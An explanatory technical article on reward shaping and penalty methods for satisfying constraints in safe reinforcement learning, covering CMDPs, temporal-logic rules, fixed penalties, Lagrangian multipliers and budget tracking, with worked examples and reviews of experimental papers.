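# Reward shaping for constraint satisfaction in reinforcement learning

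## Constraints, rewards and shaping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In many tasks the designer also wants the agent to respect a constraint. For example, a robot should stay out of a hazardous area, and a sales assistant should not recommend a financial product before it knows the customer's circumstances. Often the behaviour that earns the most reward breaks the constraint. Reward shaping for constraint satisfaction is a group of methods that add an extra reward during training so that the agent respects the constraint and still does its task.

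These methods belong to the wider field of safe reinforcement learning. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the field roughly into methods that build safety into the learning objective and methods that change the agent's actions from outside. Reward shaping is an example of the first, and a shield, which is a filter that removes or replaces dangerous actions, is an example of the second. Some methods use both approaches.

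### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state s'. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. In the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls this assumption central to many formulations.

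A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The discounted return of one run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. When a designer adds further rewards for training purposes, it helps to keep a separate name for the discounted sum of the original reward alone: the task return.

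The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Many algorithms estimate Q-values from experience and pick the action with the highest estimate.

Consider an agent at a fork with two routes to a goal. The goal pays 1 on arrival and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Every other step pays 0, every action has a certain outcome, and γ = 0.95. The short route takes 4 actions, and the second of them enters a hazard. The safe route takes 8 actions and never touches the hazard. The first action's reward has weight 1, so the fourth has weight 0.95³ and the eighth 0.95⁷:

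- short route: 0.95³ = 0.857
- safe route: 0.95⁷ = 0.698

The Q-values along the short route, worked back from the goal, are 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and 0.857. At the fork, the agent compares 0.857 with 0.698 for the longer route and walks into the hazard. The reward does not depend on the hazard, and the gap of 0.159 comes entirely from discounting. With γ = 1, the two routes would tie.

### Adding a constraint

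A constrained MDP (CMDP) is the usual way to formalise a task with constraints. It adds a cost signal c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a limit d. The goal is to maximise the expected task return over all policies whose expected total cost is at most d. Because the limit only rules out policies, the best return with the constraint is never higher than the best return without it.

Many algorithms start from this form because, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return. If both use the same discount factor, the expected return under the combined reward r − λc is the original expected return minus λ times the expected cost. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore treat the constraint as a penalty of weight λ, provided that someone finds a suitable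 λ.

In the two-route example, let entering the hazard cost 1, leave the cost undiscounted, and set d = 0.1. The best policy for this CMDP takes the short route at random in one episode out of ten, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of 0.714, slightly better than the 0.698 from always taking the safe route. Under an expected-cost limit, a policy that maximises return will incur all the cost the limit allows if doing so raises the return.

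### Three meanings of "safe"

Whether that policy counts as safe depends on what the designer meant. The word covers at least three different demands in this literature:

- low expected cost: the average total cost per episode is at most d;
- low probability of ever violating: the chance that an episode contains any unsafe state is at most δ;
- no violation at all: that chance is zero.

In the two-route example, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation because an episode enters the hazard at most once. The two can differ when an episode can contain many violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. A policy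 with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean. A limit on expected cost cannot distinguish the two policies, but a limit on the probability of at least one violation can, because that probability is 0.1 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, any episode with a violation has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that an expected-cost limit is a conservative substitute for a probability limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that an expected-cost constraint with a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint, though the two formulations are not equivalent. The inequality also requires undiscounted costs. With a cost discount factor of 0.95,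 a violation certain to happen at step 50 contributes only 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 to the expected cost, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with the budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten costliest. Those averages were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on mean cost, however, so they are weak evidence that an acceptable average can hide dangerous episodes. The clearest example is constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known CMDP algorithm, on the task PointGoal1. Over three training runs its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

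A probability limit can seem stricter than it is if it covers only a short period. If the chance of violation is 1% per episode, the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent episodes is about 63%.

The strictest requirement suits a region that the agent must never enter. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that controlling the accumulated cost is insufficient in such cases, and that the largest cost anywhere along a trajectory should be controlled instead. A CMDP can express this requirement exactly in one case, when d = 0 and each unsafe step incurs a cost. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means a cost of zero with probability 1, which in theory rules out violations. In practice, a learning algorithm's estimate from a finite number of episodes cannot guarantee that the expected cost is zero.

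### Safety during training and safety afterwards

All three demands can apply to the finished policy, to every policy the agent tries while it learns, or to both. The difference matters for shaping because an extra reward influences the agent only through learning.

Agents have to explore, commonly by picking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Suppose the agent in the two-route example has learned to prefer the safe route, ε = 0.1 and the fork offers two actions. The agent still starts down the short route in 5% of episodes, or about 50 times in 1,000. Once the designer switches exploration off, it stops taking the short route. The finished policy is safe, but the agent visited the hazard many times during training, both before and after it learned to prefer the safe route.

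Constraint violations during training may not matter in a simulator, but on a physical robot they can be the main problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) object that the common expected-cost methods typically guarantee the constraint only in the limit and may violate it an unbounded number of times during training. For several of the most widely used algorithms, including CPO, the tables in Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee during training or even after convergence.

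In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) apply the distinction to reward shaping. An agent that learns from rewards based on a safety rule will minimise the risk of violations after training. To be safe during training as well, it needs some restriction on its exploration.

A method that is safe "throughout training" can still violate the constraint in individual episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove a safety result of this kind for their own method, which adjusts each policy update to preserve the constraint. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a small margin of the limit. The margin shrinks as the method collects more episodes per update and its estimates become less biased. The result bounds an average over each policy's episodes (or a probability, if that is the chosen constraint),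 not the outcome of every episode. The researchers also acknowledge that their robot experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

### Rules about sequences of events

A cost on hazardous states can express "never enter this area", but many rules concern the order of events, for example "do not drive until the gate is open". To state such a rule precisely, the designer needs a set of basic facts, such as "the gate is open" or "the car is driving", and a labelling function that maps each state and action to the set of facts that hold there. Some authors label only the states. A run of the agent then produces a sequence of labels, and the rule applies to that sequence.

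Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In the two-route example, the rule to avoid the hazard is G ¬hazard, which must hold at each moment and doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The gate rule is ¬drive W open, which means that the car must not drive before the gate opens. W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the gate to ever open.

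Both rules are safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. For example, once the car has driven with the gate unopened, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety property, because the agent might still arrive however long it has wandered.

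Software can translate an LTL safety rule into an automaton, a finite set of memory states that change with each new label. The automaton for the gate rule has three:

| Current memory state | Gate open | Gate closed, car drives | Gate closed, car does not drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Opened | Violated | Waiting |
| Opened | Opened | Opened | Opened |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

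Now suppose that the gate opens, then closes again before the car has moved. The agent sees a closed gate, as it did at the beginning. Driving would have broken the rule then but would not now, because the rule as written requires only that the gate has opened at some point. (A designer who wants the gate open at the moment of driving should write G(drive → open), which needs no memory.) A policy that depends only on the raw state must behave the same way in both situations, so it either risks breaking the rule or passes up driving that the rule permits. Goodall and Belardinelli state more generally that, for rules more complex than a simple invariant, such policies may miss the required safety level or perform worse than necessary.

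The remedy is to let the agent see the automaton's state q along with the environment's state s. The pairs (s, q) form a new MDP, the product MDP, in which the Markov property holds again for everything the rule depends on. The probability of keeping the rule is then one minus the probability of ever reaching a pair with q = "violated", so the rule about history becomes a set of states to avoid, like the hazard. A program can update q from the labels it observes at each step, as *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes, so no one has to list all the pairs beforehand. Reward machines, which *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) describes, use a similar internal state to give different rewards for the same environment state and action after different histories.

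Numerical limits can require memory too. Castellano and colleagues show this with a small MDP in which damage must never exceed Δ units in an episode. Going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory cannot count its left moves, so if it goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes do so more than Δ times. Its only safe choice is therefore to go right at once, which earns the least reward. Adding the remaining damage budget to the state solves this problem. For an ordinary limit on expected cost, by contrast, policies without memory are sufficient.

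The automaton detects a violation when it happens, but it doesn't represent which events can follow which in the environment. An abstract transition model does this in simplified form. For the parking gate, it could have three situations: the car inside with the gate closed, the car inside with the gate open, and the car outside. Pressing a button can open the gate, and driving through the open gate can take the car outside. The model leaves out how the car steers, how long the gate takes and how likely each outcome is, but a program can still use it to work out in advance that the car should press the button before driving. Goodall and Belardinelli call this type of model a safety abstraction, and note that designers often build it from prior knowledge and a pessimistic view of the environment.

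### Extra rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to r during training to guide the agent. Many papers call it an intrinsic reward when the agent or its designer computes it, rather than the environment. A penalty is a negative extra reward for unsafe states or actions. Bista uses the example of drones that serve as flying base stations, with a reward that combines service quality, energy use, collisions and rule violations in a weighted sum. If the weights on the safety terms are too low, the trained drones may break the constraints because doing so earns a higher combined reward.

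In the two-route example, an extra reward reverses the agent's choice only if it lowers the short route's return by more than 0.159 relative to the safe route's, as a large enough penalty on the hazard does. An extra reward that changes both returns by the same amount leaves the choice unchanged. Potential-based shaping, which bases the extra reward on changes in how promising the agent's state is, changes both returns equally under certain conditions.

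An extra reward of the second type can still be very useful because the safe route is hard to find. Suppose that each state offers four actions, only one of which continues a given route, and that any other action ends the attempt. An agent that acts at random completes the short route about once in 256 attempts and the safe route about once in 65,536. Until it first completes a route, it receives no reward and has nothing to learn from. Small rewards for progress could greatly shorten that search. They would be enough if something else, such as a shield, kept the agent out of the hazard. Without a shield, an agent that learns well under such rewards ends up on the short route. The first thing to establish about any proposed extra reward is therefore whether it changes the ranking of the two routes or only helps the agent learn.

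## Fixed penalties for breaking a constraint

The simplest extra reward for enforcing a constraint is a fixed penalty p for each violation. The designer only has to choose p.

In the two-route example, the agent enters the hazard on its second action, so the penalty counts as 0.95p at the fork:

- short route: 0.857 − 0.95p
- safe route: 0.698

The safe route becomes best once 0.95p exceeds 0.159, or when p is above about 0.167. Raising p further does not change the best policy. The agent never enters the hazard, so it never incurs the penalty, and its task return is 0.698 whether p is 1 or 1,000. With a penalty below the threshold, such as p = 0.1, the agent still takes the short route and the penalty only lowers its total reward.

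The threshold depends on the agent's alternatives. If the safe route took 12 actions instead of 8, its return would be 0.569, and p would have to exceed 0.304. A designer who doesn't know the length of the safe route in advance cannot calculate the threshold and must either choose a high penalty by guesswork or experiment.

### Limits that allow some violations

Now suppose that the agent may enter the hazard in at most half of its episodes, so d = 0.5. As with the limit of 0.1, the best policy uses up the whole allowance. It now takes each route half the time and earns (0.857 + 0.698)/2 = 0.778. Let x be the probability of taking the short route. With a penalty of p, the expected return is

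0.698 + x(0.159 − 0.95p)

This is a straight line in x. For p below 0.167 it rises, so the best policy always takes the short route. For p above 0.167 it falls, so the best policy always takes the safe route. At exactly p = 0.159/0.95 the line is flat and every x earns 0.698, including x = 1, which breaks the limit. The half-and-half mix is then one of the best policies, but the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it to the others. (This value of p corresponds to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which other methods search for during training.)

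If the designer could subtract a penalty on the excess over the limit, λ·max(0, x − 0.5) with λ above 0.159, the best choice would be x = 0.5. But a fixed reward for a single step cannot depend on x, because x describes the policy's behaviour over many episodes.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, give an example of a worse failure. The task is to choose a number θ between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos θ, subject to sin θ ≤ ε. As θ grows, cos θ falls and sin θ rises, so the solution is the point where sin θ = ε. For ε = 0.5, this is θ = 0.524, where cos θ = 0.866. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the task is to minimise cos θ + c·sin θ. For any c ≥ 0 this curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one end:

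- for c below 1, the minimum is at θ = π/2, where sin θ is 1, twice the limit;
- for c above 1, the minimum is at θ = 0, where cos θ is 1 instead of 0.866;
- for c = 1, the two ends tie with a value of 1, while the correct solution has a value of 1.366.

In the cos/sin example, no value of c makes the correct solution even one of the best, whereas in the CMDP one value of p at least produces a tie, because a policy can randomise. The agent can mix the two routes to reach any combination of expected cost and expected return on the straight line between them, and the constrained optimum lies on that line. In the cos/sin example, θ is a single choice. The possible pairs of sin θ and cos θ form a quarter circle, and every point between its ends is worse than the straight line joining them. If the solver could pick θ = 0 and θ = π/2 with probability one half each, the expected values of sin θ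 and cos θ would both be 0.5, which is better than 0.866. With c = 1, this mix would tie with the two ends.

The same failure can occur in reinforcement learning if the agent must use a deterministic policy. For example, a third route could take 7 actions, return 0.735, and enter the hazard on its second action half the time. With d = 0.5, this is the best permitted route. But it beats the short route only when p is above 0.257 and the safe route only when p is below 0.077, so no fixed penalty would lead the agent to choose it.

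### Penalties that rule out every violation

Fixed penalties are better suited to a limit of zero. With d = 0, any cost exceeds the limit, so a penalty on violations is also a penalty on the excess. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism. The remaining problem is how large p must be.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for runtime assurance systems. Such a system lets a vehicle or aircraft use an experimental controller and switches to a trusted backup controller when necessary. The researchers model the vehicle as a system with n states in which every action has a certain outcome. Task rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and γ is less than 1. They replace the reward in every unsafe state with

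−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

A safe policy exists if and only if the best return under the new rewards is zero or more. In that case, any policy without memory or randomness that achieves this return is safe and has the highest task return of any safe policy.

The proof shows that the penalty outweighs all the reward the agent could collect. A policy without memory or randomness that reaches an unsafe state must do so within its first n steps, because after that it only revisits earlier states. If it reaches one at step k, the discounted penalty is r_max·γᵏ/(γⁿ(1 − γ)). Since k is less than n, this is more than r_max/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r_max at every step forever. Every unsafe policy of this kind therefore has a negative return, while every safe policy has a return of at least zero.

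The formula can give a far larger penalty than a task needs. In the two-route example, which has 12 states, it gives a penalty of 37, about 220 times the actual threshold. The penalty grows exponentially with the number of states, n. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is about 4 × 10⁴⁵, too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of time steps in an episode. For 400 steps, γ = 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty is about 1,485. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula also divides by the smallest probability of any path of n steps. With 12 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the worst-case estimate of that probability is 0.1¹², which makes the penalty a trillion times larger.

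The theorem describes the best policy under the new rewards, which a learning algorithm may not find. In one scenario, where a vehicle follows a leader driving in circles, the researchers had to double the width of the neural network to get a safe policy. They tested each network after every training iteration and kept the best-performing version that had no violations. The chosen policies stayed safe when the researchers changed the follower's starting position and speed, in scenarios where two standard switching methods often caused violations. This is good evidence that the penalty is usable in practice, but the trained networks' safety depended on testing and selection as well as on the theorem.

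Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks with uncertain outcomes in which perfect safety may be impossible. Their tasks have no discounting, and every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, which can still be well above zero. Their "minmax penalty" depends on these quantities:

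- R_MIN and R_MAX, the smallest and largest task rewards for a single step;
- the diameter D, which is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it;
- the controllability C, which measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, take the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest of these differences.

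The minmax penalty is the smaller of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C. If the reward in every unsafe state is below this number, every optimal policy is safe. A less safe policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D in rewards along the way, but it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, which adds an expected loss of at least C times the size of the penalty.

The researchers illustrate this with a chain of four states in which each step gives a reward of −1. The agent can step straight into the unsafe state or reach the goal in two steps. When outcomes are certain, D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2, the threshold at which walking to the goal becomes the better choice. If the intended moves fail with probability 0.4, C drops to 0.2, which makes the penalty five times larger because the formula divides by C. D also rises because the agent takes longer to get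 through the chain. A noisier environment therefore needs a larger penalty, since careful behaviour improves safety less there.

The minmax penalty is enough to make the optimal policy safe, but a smaller penalty sometimes works too, contrary to the theorem that any higher reward makes the optimal policy unsafe. In the two-route example without discounting, if the episode ends when the agent enters the hazard, then D = 8 and C = 1, so the formula gives −8. But the safe route earns 1, so it is best for any hazard reward below 1. The definition of C should also exclude pairs of equally safe policies. Otherwise, having two safe routes, for example, would make C zero and the penalty infinite.

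Both D and C depend on all possible policies, so an agent cannot easily measure them, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an estimate instead. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far. In unsafe states, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is smaller. They tested this on a harder version of the navigation task PointGoal1 in which any collision ends the episode. Over ten training runs, their agent collided much less often than the same algorithm without the penalty, and less often than CPO with a cost limit of zero. It also earned lower returns and took wide detours around the hazards.

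### The cost of too large a penalty

Every p above the threshold gives the same best policy in the two-route example, but one drawback of a very large p is slower learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid where the agent must pass lava to reach a goal worth 1, and where a random action replaces the chosen one a quarter of the time. Agents learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small and needed more steps to settle on a policy when it was large.

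A large penalty can also change the best policy when the task can't be done without some risk. Suppose that the second action on the safe route slips into the hazard 1% of the time, and that the agent can also wait at the fork forever and earn nothing. The safe route then has an expected return of 0.698 − 0.0095p, which is negative for p above 73.5, so the best policy above that penalty is never to move. This is correct if the designer wants no violations at all, but a designer who would have accepted a 1% risk gets an agent that does not do its task.

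Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large penalties, and that the policies otherwise become too cautious or keep violating the constraint. They make this point while introducing a competing method, but the calculations above support it.

### Tuning and accountability

Finding a suitable penalty often requires training the agent repeatedly. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that must have at least half of its parameters set to zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that met this target to within one percentage point. Two runs found one penalty that was too low and one that was too high, and the other five narrowed the gap. Earlier work they cite reports that a method that adjusts the penalty during training can solve the same problem in one run.

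In their other experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The penalty that came closest to the target met the constraint with 74% accuracy. When the algorithm adjusted the penalty itself, 15 of 20 adjustment speeds hit the target, with 84% accuracy. The researchers admit that a finer search might well find a fixed penalty that works.

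They explain that a penalty is hard to choose because it only sets an exchange rate between violations and reward, so the effect of a penalty of 5 depends on the scale of the rewards and on the agent's alternatives. A limit such as "at most one collision in 1,000 episodes" specifies the result directly and means the same thing in every task. With several constraints, the designer also has to choose all the penalties together. The search is easier for a limit of zero than in these experiments, because a wide range of penalties can be correct, but the designer still has to find out whether a given penalty is in that range.

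Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. If a team states a limit, other people can check whether the system meets it and can see when someone relaxes it. A team that only sets a penalty can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. For example, developers of a language model that must never give unsafe answers might end up accepting a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone stating that trade-off. This criticism applies more to how people specify requirements than to the mathematics. A team could largely answer it by publishing a limit and testing against it, whatever training method it used.

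In the position paper, the researchers criticize fixed penalties only for requirements that are not negotiable. For preferences, or for quantities without a clear threshold, they consider a penalty the more natural choice. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple to implement and often produce adequate results, and that constrained methods can be harder to run because the adjusted penalty may oscillate or diverge. In the cos/sin example, the plain version of their recommended method does not converge, so they had to add a damping term. They acknowledge that a system that meets its constraint on training data may break it on new data, whichever method the designer uses.

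### Experiments with fixed penalties

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of penalties and a safety layer, a type of shield that changes an action only as much as needed to keep the agent within its limits. In two of their four simulated tasks, a ball followed a moving target, and in the other two, a spaceship flew to a target between walls. An episode ended when the ball left its region or the spaceship touched a wall. For the penalty method, the researchers set the reward to −1 (ball) or −1,000 (spaceship) whenever the agent came within a set margin of the boundary. They tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, with ten training runs for each. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

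A significant share of the evaluation episodes ended in violations at every margin, and the researchers found no clear relation between the margin and the number of violations. There were no violations with the safety layer. The best margin improved on training without a penalty in the ball tasks, but the penalty made the returns highly negative in the spaceship tasks.

This experiment is weaker evidence against penalties than it first appears. Dalal and colleagues varied where the penalty applied but not how large it was. They also counted violations from the first episode, including those made before the agent had learned anything from its penalties. The safety layer's count of zero excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that the researchers used to train the layer's model, and those episodes could also end in a violation. The result does support Könighofer and colleagues'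 point about safety during training.

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) report a more complete failure in tutoring software that chooses exercises for students. The reward measures the student's engagement, and separate costs record steps on which the student learns nothing or faces too little challenge. Their method forbids exercises whose prerequisites the student has not mastered and adjusts the penalties on the costs during training. One of the agents they compared it with uses fixed penalties of 0.5 and 1 on two of the costs.

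In a simulation with 15 concepts and ten training runs, the agents with and without fixed penalties both had an engagement return of 34.64 and a score of 69.92 on an index that multiplies engagement by the size of the violations. MC-CPO had a return of 32.73 and an index score of 44.47. In a simulation with 25 concepts, the researchers tried five weights between 0.05 and 5 for the extra reward, and all five gave the same scores as no extra reward.

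Identical scores over a hundredfold range of weights suggest that the extra reward had no effect on training. Olukola and Rahimi describe it in two different ways, first as a penalty on the two costs and later as a bonus for gains in mastery. They explain the result by saying that mastery barely changes from one step to the next, so the bonus is close to zero whatever its weight. That explanation does not fit a penalty on the costs, which were large. From the reported totals for 15 concepts, assuming that they all use the same discounting, the penalised return of each policy would be:

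- agent without penalties: 34.64 − 0.5 × 0.917 − 27.14 = 7.0
- MC-CPO: 32.73 − 0.5 × 0.871 − 23.14 = 9.2

If the agent really received the fixed penalties, it failed to find a better policy that existed. The paper also describes a much simpler test with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 but violates the constraint, and the other earns 0.6 without violating it, so any penalty above 0.4 should make the permitted action best. The researchers list an agent with fixed penalties among the methods for this test, but their tables include no results for it. The study is therefore poor evidence that penalties cannot work in tutoring.

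*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) uses a penalty to create a safety margin, whereas the penalties in the experiments above were meant to enforce a limit the designer already had. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal behind two pillars. The policy receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the location of the goal, but no information about the pillars, which stand in almost the same place in every episode. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside a pillar, whether the arm passes at 1 mm or 10 cm. Because every step also reduces the reward, the best path passes as close to the pillar as possible, and the arm will hit a pillar thicker than the ones it trained with.

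Hao adds a penalty when the arm is within 80 mm of a pillar's surface. The penalty grows with the square of the arm's progress from that boundary towards the surface, where it reaches 1.5 per step. Despite the name "artificial potential field", this is not potential-based shaping, because it penalises the arm's position rather than the change from one position to the next, and it is meant to change which policy is best.

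The arm trained with pillars of radius 30 mm, and Hao then tested it with radii up to 55 mm. Safe success is the percentage of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without a collision:

| Reward | Training runs | Clearance at 30 mm | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
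| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 50 times larger reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% of episodes to 1.0%, but it did not reliably produce a margin. Only two of the ten runs kept a safe success rate of at least 50% with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity penalty. Those 30 runs also included a penalty for passing over the top of the pillars, but in a separate test that penalty alone gave a clearance of only 8.4 mm.

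With the proximity penalty, the arm's path was about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of episodes, compared with 99.0% without the penalty. The policy cannot detect how thick a pillar is, so it follows the same path every time, and the average clearance shrinks as pillars get thicker, to 22.9 mm at a pillar radius of 55 mm. Hao tested only one simulated task and did not rule out that a collision penalty above 10 would work better. Hao also did not compare these agents with agents trained on pillars of varying thickness, which would be another way to prepare the arm for thicker ones.

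## Extra rewards that are learned or adjusted during training

A designer who cannot calculate the right penalty in advance can let the training algorithm adjust it. The most common way to solve a CMDP adjusts the penalty by comparing the agent's measured cost with the limit. Other methods change what the agent observes, predict danger, or give a bonus for keeping the cost low.

### The Lagrangian method

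The Lagrangian method trains the agent on the combined reward r − λc, but treats the weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, as a second quantity to learn. At regular intervals the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected total cost J_c and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. While the cost is above the limit d, λ rises, which increases the penalty for violations. While the cost is below d, λ falls, but never below zero, because a negative weight would reward violations.

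In the two-route example, suppose that d = 0.1, η = 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. As with a fixed penalty, the agent prefers the short route until λ exceeds about 0.167.

| Update | λ before | Best route | Expected cost | λ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | short | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | short | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | safe | 0 | 0.17 |
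| 4 | 0.17 | safe | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | short | 1 | 0.25 |

From here the pattern repeats: nine rounds on the safe route lower λ from 0.25 to 0.16, and one round on the short route raises it back to 0.25. Over each ten-round cycle, the average cost is 0.1 and the average return is 0.714, which are exactly the values of the best policy for this CMDP. But no single policy in the cycle has these values, because nine never enter the hazard, leaving the allowance unused, and the tenth enters it in every episode. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary round and keeps the latest policy could end up with the tenth. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the agent still switches between the two routes.

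A neural network's policy changes more gradually, which smooths the jumps but adds a delay. Belouadah and colleagues describe this as a lag in the multiplier λ. After a period of slack, λ is too small, so the agent breaks the limit until λ catches up. By then, λ may be so large that the agent becomes too cautious. They cite work from 1987 on these oscillations.

In 2019, Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning with reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which has a convergence guarantee. RCPO adds the weighted penalty to the agent's reward and updates λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) states that this use of several timescales guarantees convergence to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint. A 2020 method updates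 λ with a PID controller, a tool from engineering, so that λ responds to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess.

Belouadah and colleagues reduce the lag in CSPO by adding a second penalty to the training objective:

(α/2) · w · max(0, J_c − d)²

The weight w is one over the squared length of the cost's gradient, so the correction is stronger where changing the policy has little effect on the cost. While the policy is over the limit, this term has the same effect as raising the multiplier from λ to λ + αw(J_c − d). The increase takes effect at once and disappears when the policy is back within the limit. Unlike a fixed penalty, this term can make a mixture of routes the best choice. In the two-route example, if the algorithm directly chooses the probability x of taking the short route, with α = w = 1, the best x at λ = 0.16 is 0.107 instead of 1.

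Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Near the end of training, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine. A standard Lagrangian agent and its PID version each exceeded the limit on four tasks, and the standard agent's highest average cost was 30.5. CSPO also had a higher return than the standard agent on eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running task, however, the PID version stayed within the limit and had a higher return than CSPO (2,798 versus 2,008).

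### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Even a multiplier that has settled controls only an average over episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that an optimal policy for a CMDP may combine rare catastrophes with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. One remedy is to let the agent observe how much of its cost budget remains in the current episode. The remaining budget b starts at d and changes after each step:

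b ← (b − c)/γ

Dividing by γ is necessary when the limit applies to discounted costs, because later costs count for less and the same budget allows more of them. Without discounting, the agent only subtracts each cost as it occurs. Castellano and colleagues' agent needed the same information to go left exactly Δ times before turning right.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds this number to the state and penalises the agent once the budget has run out, with a penalty weight that grows during training. The limit applies to each episode, which is stricter than limiting the average. In the two-route example with d = 0.1, entering the hazard once incurs a cost of 1 and uses up the whole budget. With a large enough penalty, the best policy always takes the safe route and earns 0.698, rather than the 0.714 that the expected-cost limit permits. Because the budget is an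 input to the policy, a designer can change the limit after training.

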